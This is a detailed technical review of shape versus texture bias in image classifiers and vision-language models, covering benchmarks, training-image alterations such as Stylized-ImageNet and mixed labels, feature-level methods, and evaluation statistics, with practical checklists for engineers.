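| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 93% | not given |
| Imagen (image generator) | 99% | not given |
| People | 96% | about 80% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is mostly of historical interest. ViT-22B's 87% was a record in February 2023, and the generators beat it that September. Figures for the multimodal models in use in late 2026 are hard to find, so anyone choosing one will probably have to run the test themselves.

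In March 2026, Kim and colleagues tested six image encoders, the part of a system that turns a picture into a representation. Three were versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three were versions of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions. The researchers put a linear classifier on top of each fixed encoder. All six preferred shape on the images that show one cue at a time. On the 2018 images, all three DINOv2 versions differed reliably from an even split, but only one OpenCLIP version did. These tests establish that a preference exists, but they don't show how large it is or which cue would decide the answer for a horse.

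### Classifying with an image generator

An image generator produces a picture from a text description. To classify with one, Jaini and colleagues added random noise to the test picture and had the generator clean it up once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". The class with the reconstruction closest to the original was the answer. For Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which are diffusion models (generators that learn by removing noise), the answer is the class y with the smallest average of

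w_t · ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the test picture, x_t is the same picture with noise of level t, and x̃ is the reconstruction for class y. The weight w_t is larger at low noise levels. Parti instead generates a picture piece by piece, so it can directly compute how probable the test picture is under each description.

The diffusion method needs at least one reconstruction per class for every picture, and Jaini and colleagues say it does not yield a practical classifier. It is also less accurate than ViT-22B, which averaged 80% over 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures, compared with 71% for Imagen and 69% for Stable Diffusion. Parti averaged 58%, only two points more than an ordinary ResNet-50, although its shape bias is four times as high. Measuring shape bias is therefore a poor substitute for testing accuracy directly under changed conditions.

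### Which causes experiments have isolated

Models with a high shape bias differ from the 2018 networks in many ways at once. The table lists the closest available comparison for each suspected cause of the higher bias.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Shape bias | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | ResNet-50 without and with diffusion-style noise | 21% → 57% | Nothing reported |
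| Captions and more varied data | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and as CLIP's encoder | 22% → 21% | How the model produces its answer |
| Attention | CLIP with ResNet-50, and with ViT-L/14 | 21% → 60% | Size of the encoder |
| Scale | EVA-02-CLIP with 5 billion and with 8 billion weights | 64% → 58% | Possibly training data and resolution |
| Resolution | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 and at 336 pixels | 60% → 61% | Some extra training |

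Only the first row is a controlled experiment. Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise hides fine texture and leaves the outline, which would make a diffusion model rely more on shape. When they also added the noise to the test pictures, the ResNet-50's shape bias rose further, to 78%, but its accuracy on the 17 altered sets fell from 57% to 43%. Gavrikov and colleagues raised the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B from 59% to as much as 89.5% without retraining, by adding noise to the test pictures, but accuracy again fell.

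Noise can't fully explain the generators' shape bias, because Parti is not a diffusion model and still reaches 92%. Low resolution can't fully explain it either. Imagen worked on images only 64 pixels wide, which removes much of the texture, but Stable Diffusion used 512 pixels and scored 93%. The three generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in their data, architecture and use of a language encoder, and nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the generative objective.

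Training with captions may help a model prefer shape in some set-ups, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP's training on captioned web pictures did not increase the shape bias of a ResNet-50, and DINOv2 prefers shape although it was trained without captions. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reports that guiding an encoder with language during training shifted its answers clearly towards shape, in a test on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a collection of very small pictures.

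Attention looks more promising, although CLIP's transformer is also much larger than its ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT, which combine local detail step by step, were more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer. This suggests that seeing the whole image at once is not enough by itself to make a model sensitive to shape. However, Hermann and colleagues concluded in 2020 that training data matters more than architecture.

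Fine-tuning can reduce a pretrained model's shape bias. A CLIP ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 59.8% as released and 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, while the share of answers matching either shape or texture changed little (83.8% and 82.8%). ViT-22B kept a shape bias of 87% after fine-tuning on the same dataset, so the loss is not inevitable. An engineer who chooses a model for its published shape bias should measure that bias again after fine-tuning.

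### Changing the cue with a prompt

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models which of sixteen classes best described each conflict image. Most models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. GPT-4V was an exception at 48%, and it refused about a tenth of the questions.

They then changed the wording of the question. Some prompts asked the model to "identify the primary shape" or texture in the image. Others came from an automated search, in which a second language model proposed a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and tried again. With InternVL-Chat 1.1, the search found prompts that gave shape biases between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the final measurement, so the effect on new images would probably be smaller.

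The neutral prompt gave a shape bias of 68%, which the best prompts lowered by 19 points but raised by only 4. The encoder evidently passes on texture information that the model's ordinary answers do not reflect, but prompting does little to make a horse classifier use outlines. People show a similar limit in the other direction, with a shape bias of about 70% even when told to ignore shape.

A model's confidence does not show whether shape and texture conflict. Gavrikov and colleagues found that three models gave nearly all the probability to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images. The model could therefore confidently label a sleek cat "horse" without "cat" being its second choice, even if the encoder had detected the cat's outline.

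CLIP's shape bias may also depend on the prompt, although the evidence conflicts. Jaini and colleagues report a shape bias of 80% for CLIP ViT-L/14 with one prompt and 57% with an average over 80 prompts. Gavrikov and colleagues got 60% and 61%. They used a different single prompt, but it is unclear whether that accounts for the whole difference.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to find out whether CLIP models rely on backgrounds. They collected wildlife photographs, sorted them by background and used one CLIP model to select the 45 animal classes for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each class, they used photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy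 background as the hard group. The model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bear photographs with snow backgrounds, for example, and 70.9% of those with grass.

The table shows how other CLIP models performed. LAION and DataComp are datasets of captioned web images, and DataComp is more strictly filtered. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Hard errors ÷ easy errors |
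|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

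Better filtering and larger encoders both reduced the drop, while five times as much data from the same source made almost no difference to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. These models make fewer errors on both groups, but the last column shows that an animal on the hard background is still almost twice as likely to be mislabeled. Sarridis and colleagues similarly found that a model's size hardly predicts its worst-group accuracy.

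Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models on the hard group. That comparison is unfair to CLIP because they chose the classes and backgrounds from a CLIP model's failures. *From What to How* (2025) used a different mix of misleading pictures and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. CLIP did worse when a label had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained text.

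### How much of the drop comes from the background

Two later studies question whether the hard photographs are hard because of their backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated each animal from its background before classifying it, and two of the stronger CLIP models still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points between the easy and hard photographs. The hard photographs must therefore differ in other ways too, such as the animal's pose.

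Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, traced individual errors to regions of the image. Their method groups similar image patches, blocks the encoder's attention to one group at a time and records how much the match with the predicted label weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly in the background. By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of a CLIP model's errors on the easy group and 7.3% on the hard group. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group, so background-driven errors explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

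This method probably understates the role of backgrounds. A background can change a close decision between a jaguar and a cheetah even when the model's evidence comes mostly from the animal, and the method would attribute that decision to the animal. It also doesn't separate an animal's coat from its outline.

Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to change the backgrounds, placing objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each. A CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points of accuracy on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited pictures may explain some of the loss, although people who compared them with the originals rated how well the object was preserved at 4.86 out of 5, according to the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*.

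Shrinking the object hurt performance far more than moving or rotating it. The table covers three of the 18 encoders, including one from the 2025 SigLIP 2 family. "Background errors" is the share of all errors that the method attributes to the background.

| Encoder | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, object also shrunk | Background errors, new backgrounds | Background errors, object also shrunk |
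|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 36.4% | 20.3% | 39.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

When the animal is small, like the horse far off in a field, even the best of the 18 encoders gets most pictures wrong, and the background's share of errors roughly doubles. Smaller patches seem to help. With the same training data, an encoder with 16-pixel patches made 30.5% background errors on shrunken objects, compared with 50.7% for the one with 32-pixel patches. Higher resolution made little difference. SigLIP 2 was slightly less accurate on shrunken objects at 512 pixels than at 384.

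### Unusual textures and planted shortcuts

CounterAnimal is about backgrounds, whereas ImageNet-X also covers texture. For Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its class and marked what was different, choosing from sixteen factors such as pose, texture and lighting. The measure is

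error ratio = error rate on pictures with that factor / error rate on all pictures

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had an error rate 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate when the main difference in a picture was its texture, an object partly hidden by others, or an unusual subtype, such as an unusual breed. It therefore misclassified about a third of the pictures whose main difference was texture. The ratios were similar across architectures and training methods among the 2,200 models in the study. More training data raised accuracy on every factor, but training methods designed for robustness brought no significant improvement.

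A classifier that relied on texture would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. ImageNet's labels are least reliable for the factors on which models do worst, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers. The typical pictures were those a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so what counts as "unusual" depends on one convolutional network.

For a shortcut based on position, the architecture may matter more. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a small white square to each training picture, and its position indicated the class. They compared accuracy on test pictures with and without the square. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy without it, fully connected networks lost more, and vision transformers with positional encodings lost the most. Higher learning rates increased the reliance on the square.

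This is weak evidence for choosing an architecture. It comes from a two-page student abstract that reports results only in charts and contradicts itself. According to its summary, transformers without positional encodings are more prone to the shortcut, but its results show the reverse. The results make sense, because positional encodings make it easy to learn where a mark is. But fur can appear anywhere in a picture, so resistance to a positional shortcut is no reason to expect resistance to a texture shortcut.

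### What to ask before adopting a model

1. **Does the published figure describe the model as it will run?** Fine-tuning, noise in the input and possibly the prompt can each change shape bias by 20 points or more. Repeat the test on the final version.
2. **What are the error rates on typical and on unusual pictures?** Ask for both, since a smaller drop may only mean that the model makes fewer errors everywhere. If the ratio stays near two, a larger model will reduce the failures on wet horses and sleek cats but will not single them out for repair.
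3. **How large will the animals be in the picture?** Test at the sizes expected in use. If many are small, compare encoders with smaller patches, or crop to the animal first.
4. **How did the developers choose the training pictures?** For CLIP models, careful filtering did more than extra quantity.
5. **Whose failures did the benchmark's designers start from?** A test built from one model's errors makes unrelated models look better.
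6. **Can the model afford the method?** A generator that needs a reconstruction for every class may suit an audit of a few hundred pictures but not a live camera.
7. **How does it do on local exceptions?** Collect about 200 pictures in which the coat or background points to the wrong class. With an error rate of 20%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, enough to separate a good candidate from a bad one.

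## Changing the training images

An engineer can weaken a shortcut before training by altering the pictures so that the cue predicts the label less reliably. In the horse and cow example, suppose the engineer copies all 10,000 pictures and repaints each copied animal in a coat drawn at random from the two species. Half the copies have the wrong coat. Across all 20,000 pictures, the coat matches the label 72.5% of the time, down from 95% in the originals. A network that relies on texture now misclassifies over a quarter of its training pictures, and the outline is the only regular cue it can use to classify them correctly.

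The original images still give texture an early advantage. After the first training step, texture contributes about 29 times as much as shape to a typical score, half the earlier ratio of 58. Training on the repainted copies alone would remove this advantage, because coat and label would then be unrelated, but the training set would no longer contain any ordinary photographs.

### Stylized-ImageNet

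Geirhos and colleagues tried both versions in the 2018 study that introduced the conflict images. They rendered every ImageNet picture once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. Because the style is picked at random, the new texture carries no information about the label.

The method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), runs the photograph and the painting through a pretrained network. For each filter, it replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the photograph's outputs F with those of the painting:

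F_new = σ_painting · (F − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

A second network turns the new outputs back into a picture. The places where a filter responds strongly stay the same, which preserves the outlines. AdaIN is much faster than the method used to make the conflict images. Using a different method also meant that a network could not pass the conflict test just by adapting to one kind of style transfer.

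The table gives top-five accuracy for a ResNet-50 and BagNets, which classify from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. Each column heading lists the training images first and the test images second.

| Model | Ordinary, ordinary | Ordinary, stylised | Stylised, stylised | Stylised, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
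| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The BagNets do badly on stylised pictures because a patch nine pixels wide now contains mostly brushwork. A good deal of local shape still survives, since a BagNet with 33-pixel patches reaches 48.9%, when guessing would give 0.5%. Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information over long distances is therefore too strong. The 82.6% in the last column also needs a caveat, because those networks had already been trained on ImageNet before they were trained on the stylised pictures.

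The next table compares four ways of training the ResNet-50. Detection means finding and naming objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The corruption score summarises errors under 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, so lower is better.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
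| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on stylised pictures alone raised shape bias from 22% to 81%, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points and improved neither detection nor the overall corruption score. Both measures improved in the two networks trained on stylised and ordinary pictures together, but Geirhos and colleagues don't report shape bias for either network. The one that finished its training on ordinary pictures had the best accuracy and detection but lost about 60% of the improvement in the corruption score.

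The overall score for the stylised network doesn't show how widely its results varied between types of image distortion. Its error score fell from 79.8 to 71.2 under Gaussian noise but rose from 79.9 to 90.9 under zoom blur. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that paintings contain too much fine detail and train the network to depend on sharp edges. Some of the increases occurred only because the network was less accurate on all photographs.

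### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Training on paintings is an extreme remedy, and most training pipelines already alter images in milder ways. Hermann and colleagues studied the origins of texture bias in 2020, and first tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, once with the shape as the label and once with the texture.

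One of the three datasets contains Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. Shape and texture are both letters in these images and differ only in scale, so this is the fairest comparison. Both networks learned to identify the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less time to learn the large ones. The networks could also learn shape from the other two datasets, which contain conflict images and images with various kinds of noise, but it is unclear how much of each cue those images preserve. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mainly from ImageNet and from how its images are prepared.

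Random cropping, which is part of that preparation, usually cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it. Small crops often lose the object's outline, so Hermann and colleagues compared random cropping with always cropping from the centre.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
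| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Centre crops raised shape bias in all four networks but lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, because they lack the variety of random crops, which helps a network generalise. A compromise is to keep random crops but raise their minimum size.

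The researchers then altered half of the training pictures at random. Applied separately, Gaussian noise raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Blanking out a square raised it only to 21.4%, and rotating the picture by quarter turns had no effect. The effects add up, as the next table shows. Each row keeps all the changes above it, and the last three columns give accuracy on ImageNet, on human-drawn sketches of the same classes and on stylised pictures.

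| Change added | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet | Sketches | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
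| More pictures altered | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Three times the training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The rise in shape bias is real, since shape answers more than tripled while the share of answers matching neither cue barely changed. But two thirds of the gain on sketches came from colour distortion alone, which did not lower accuracy. The last two steps raised shape bias by 13.5 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points, without improving performance on sketches.

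The training objective and the architecture mattered less. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels and the same alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations explain SimCLR's advantage. Among 16 architectures, the more accurate ones had a somewhat higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.66), but all of them chose texture most of the time. Replacing convolution with local attention lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the results do not cover the large transformers trained on web pictures.

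Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the networks' hidden layers and found shape information that the networks' answers leave unused. The classifiers recovered shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 6.25% for guessing. They recovered shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time from ResNet-50, just before it averages its outputs over the whole image. Shape was harder to recover from later layers in both networks, which suggests that those layers discard some of it.

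Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, used a different method and also found that a network trained on ordinary photographs already computed useful shape features, but that these had little influence on its answers. They used stylised pictures to retrain only the scale and shift applied to each filter's output, leaving the filters unchanged. The number of shape answers on 400 conflict images rose from 63 to 130.

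### Labels for both cues

Stylised pictures teach a network that texture is worthless, which is wrong for telling a lemon from an orange. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, keep both cues by labelling both:

1. Take two training pictures at random, for example a chimpanzee and a lemon.
2. Use AdaIN at half strength to give the chimpanzee the texture of the lemon.
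3. Label the result γ × chimpanzee + (1 − γ) × lemon, with γ = 0.8.
4. Train on these pictures and the originals together. Normalise the two kinds separately inside the network, so that the odd statistics of the mixed pictures do not disturb the originals.
5. In use, apply only the normalisation learned from the originals.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy. The method doubles the number of training images, so the fair comparison is with ordinary training for twice as long.

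| Network | Ordinary | Twice as long | Shape label only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6% | 79.1% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The gains over the fair baseline are 0.5 to 0.9 points. The ResNet-50's corruption score improved from 75.0 to 67.5, and its accuracy on sketches rose from 23.8% to 28.4%, slightly above the 27.9% from shape labels alone. Any γ between 0.5 and 0.9 beat ordinary training. The ResNet-50 from the 2018 results, which Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones, had far more training than its baseline. Judging by the column for longer training, the extra time alone probably does not explain its higher accuracy.

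The texture label teaches the network that a cow's coat is some evidence for "cow". With γ = 0.8, the best output for a horse with a cow's coat is still 80% horse, so the coat can help when the outline is unclear without overruling a clear outline.

### Dropping repeated patches

Informative Dropout, or InfoDrop, leaves the pictures alone and hides texture inside the network. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, start from the fact that texture repeats. A patch of fur looks like its neighbours, while a patch containing the tip of an ear does not. The method works as follows:

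1. Compare each patch p entering an early layer with the patches p′ around it, and compute its information, I = −log Σ exp(−‖p − p′‖² / 2h²). The constant h sets how similar two patches must be to count as alike.
2. Give the output computed from that patch a weight of exp(−I/T).
3. Pick outputs at random according to these weights, and set them to zero.
4. After training, remove the dropout and fine-tune the network on intact pictures.

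The neighbourhood is a 7 × 7 block of 49 patches, including the patch itself. In even fur, all 49 are nearly identical, so the sum is about 49. On a straight edge, perhaps only the seven patches along the edge match, so the sum is about 7. With the temperature T at 1, the network drops the fur seven times as often as the edge. At T = 0.5 the ratio is 49, and at a very high T both are equally likely to be dropped, as in ordinary dropout.

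Shi and colleagues took networks trained on photographs of seven classes, including horses, dogs and elephants, and tested them on cartoons, sketches and art. InfoDrop raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4% on cartoons and from 36.7% to 54.3% on sketches, but hardly changed it on art (73.7% to 74.1%). Adding Stylized-ImageNet to the pretraining gave higher accuracy on sketches than InfoDrop did (58.7%), but some Stylized-ImageNet images already have a sketch-like style. The size of InfoDrop's benefit is uncertain because, for a smaller network, one table in the paper lists a gain of 6.1 points on sketches, while the accuracies in another imply a gain of 14.8.

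InfoDrop tends to keep stripes and eyes along with the outline, because they stand out from their surroundings. It may therefore suppress the texture of a sleek or fluffy coat but do little about a zebra's stripes or a cow's bold patches.

Training can also push a network too far towards shape. As Shi and colleagues increased the shape bias by changing T, accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches first rose and then fell, and the best value of T differed among the three. Qiu and colleagues address this kind of problem by letting the balance between shape and texture vary from picture to picture. They train separate output heads for shape, texture and a mixture of both, and another head learns how much weight to give each.

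### Whether shape bias causes robustness

According to the title of the 2018 study, increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. But the study's network with a shape bias of 81% had a slightly worse corruption score than the ordinary one, which raises a doubt about that claim. Stylising pictures also makes texture useless while adding enormous variety to the training set.

Mummadi and colleagues separated the two by training with edge maps, which contain outlines but no texture or variety of style. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table gives the networks' answers to 100 conflict images, from which shape bias can be calculated, and their average accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption.

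| Altered pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

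Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell. Of the five networks trained on altered pictures, the most robust had the lowest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training pictures produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

One of their supporting claims, that the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, is true of the number of shape answers but not of the usual ratio. Robustness correlates only weakly with either measure (rank correlation of −0.14 for the number of shape answers and 0.26 for the ratio), though six networks are too few to rule out a relation. Tests with 200 classes and with three other architectures gave similar results.

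Results from adversarial training are also evidence against the idea that relying on shape protects a network from image damage in general. In their work on texture associations, Hoak and colleagues note that adversarial training can make networks more shape-biased but tends to lower their accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 66.4% to 75.3% but cut accuracy in fog from 72.4% to 54.5%.

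In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, published in January 2026, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks, most of which measure similarity to human or primate vision. They then attacked the models with tiny input changes designed to cause errors. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robustness under the weakest attack and almost none under stronger ones. Average similarity to recordings from primate brains explained at most 9%.

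This result is weaker evidence against the shape account than those averages suggest. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Robust models responded to texture more like humans do, and models that could recognise objects without their global structure tended to be less robust. The study is also purely correlational, and resistance to deliberate attack is different from robustness to fog or a wet coat.

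### Repeating the comparisons with proper statistics

Most papers on these methods report one training run or do not say how they chose the final version of the network. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each of eight methods and tested it on ten datasets. The table shows average accuracy for five of the methods. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network.

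| Training | ImageNet | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Sketches | Conflict images (by shape) | ImageNet-A (hard photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 47.3% | 22.6% | 56.0% | 22.2% | 2.0% |
| Stylised pictures only | 55.9% | 46.9% | 58.4% | 70.2% | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| Shape and texture labels | 74.4% | 48.7% | 30.8% | 60.5% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| InfoDrop | 73.3% | 47.8% | 19.0% | 56.7% | 22.8% | 2.2% |
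| DeepAugment | 73.7% | 51.3% | 34.7% | 63.5% | 29.9% | 2.6% |

When the methods were ranked on each dataset and their average ranks compared, some pairs differed significantly, but no method significantly beat ordinary training. Accuracy also depended heavily on which checkpoint (saved version of the network) was tested. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score instead of the best validation score raised accuracy on edge drawings from 19.0% to 31.7% for InfoDrop and from 22.6% to 32.6% for ordinary training. An author who did this for a new method but not for the baseline could report a false gain of about nine points.

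However, the test detects only large differences in rank. With eight methods and the seven datasets that resemble no method's training pictures, a method must rank about four places higher than another on average to count as significantly better. Based on the published accuracies, DeepAugment has an average rank of 2.3 and ordinary training 5.4, a gap of about three, which is too small to be significant. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a gain, so a rise from 22.6% to 58.4% counts no more than any other first place. Kalischek and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference does not prove that two methods perform equally well.

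Defenders of the shape account can reasonably reply that noise and blur damage outlines as well as texture, so they are a poor test of whether a network can use shape. Pictures whose texture is missing or wrong are a fairer test, and the gains on them are large. Stylised training improved accuracy on edge drawings by 36 points, while separate runs varied by only about three. Hermann and colleagues also found gains on sketches from milder changes to the training images. The edge-map network of Mummadi and colleagues may have failed because it learned thin, clean outlines that noise easily hides, and other ways of learning shape might hold up better.

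The reply works for drawings but not for silhouettes. A silhouette contains only shape, and the stylised network did no better on silhouettes than the ordinary one. The stylised network seems to have learned to cope with unusual rendering and to use the lines inside an object, more than to recognise its overall form. Altering the training pictures improves robustness to some changes, but it is unproven that shape bias is the cause, and this looks doubtful for noise, blur and weather. None of these experiments used photographs of real animals with coats unusual for their species, so they give only indirect evidence that the method would help a classifier recognise sleek cats.

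### An order of trials

Nearly all these figures come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet between 2018 and 2022. Someone fine-tuning a newer pretrained model should expect different numbers, and possibly smaller gains, but can still start with the changes that take the least work and stop when the classifier is good enough.

1. Run ordinary training at least five times, with a rule for choosing the checkpoint that does not involve the test pictures. Set aside photographs with wrong coats and with faint coats for testing.
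2. Add colour distortion, which improved accuracy on sketches and cost nothing on ImageNet. Skip it if colour is part of the signal.
3. Add mild blur and noise.
4. Raise the minimum crop size in steps from 8% towards 64%, and watch ordinary accuracy.
5. Mix pairs of pictures and label both cues, starting with γ near 0.8. The engineer's own photographs can supply the textures, since Mummadi and colleagues found them nearly as effective as paintings.
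6. Add fully stylised copies alongside the originals, never in place of them. If training ends with a stage on originals alone, repeat the robustness tests afterwards.
7. Try InfoDrop last, because its gains did not appear in the repeated runs on ImageNet.

At each step, compare the average over several runs with the baseline's, and look for signs that the alteration is destroying the signal:

- People can no longer name the altered animals. Check small and distant ones first, because brushwork or blur can erase a thin leg or an ear entirely.
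- Ordinary accuracy falls mainly in classes with similar outlines. Texture was probably part of the signal for those classes.
- Shape bias rises only because texture answers fall, while the number of shape answers stays flat.
- Shape bias keeps climbing but accuracy on the wrong-coat photographs has stopped improving.
- Accuracy on blurred pictures drops. The network may have come to depend on sharp edges, which a horse far off in a field does not have.

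## Removing nuisance variation from the features

An engineer can weaken the coat's influence on the features, the numbers a network computes from an image, instead of repainting coats in the images themselves. The methods differ mainly in how they identify which part of the features is nuisance variation.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

The oldest method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, needs only class labels. It chooses the weights w that separate the classes as widely as possible relative to the spread inside each class, by maximising

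J(w) = (wᵀ(m₁ − m₂))² / (wᵀSw)

The best weights are proportional to S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the average feature lists of the two classes and S is the covariance of the features within a class. If the features vary independently within a class, as in the horse and cow example, each feature's weight is proportional to the difference between its class averages divided by its within-class variance.

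The average texture reading is 3.6 for horses and −3.6 for cows. The 5% of animals with the wrong coat contribute 3.04 to the variance within a class, and the noise contributes 1, for a total of 4.04. The shape readings average ±0.5, with a variance of 0.01. Using half of each class difference, the weights are

- texture: 3.6 / 4.04 = 0.89
- shape: 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

A typical horse with a cow's coat scores 50 × 0.5 − 0.89 × 4 = 21.4, and the standard deviation of the score is 5.1. The horse is therefore 4.2 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the rule misclassifies about one such horse in 80,000. Unlike the first step of gradient descent, Fisher's calculation does not favour texture because its readings are larger. If the texture readings were ten times larger, the texture weight would be ten times smaller and every answer would stay the same.

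The method does need exceptions. The table repeats the calculation for other training sets.

| Coat matches label in training | Texture weight | Shape weight | Horses with a cow's coat classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.89 | 50 | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 2.40 | 50 | 99.7% |
| 99.9% | 3.75 | 50 | 94.5% |
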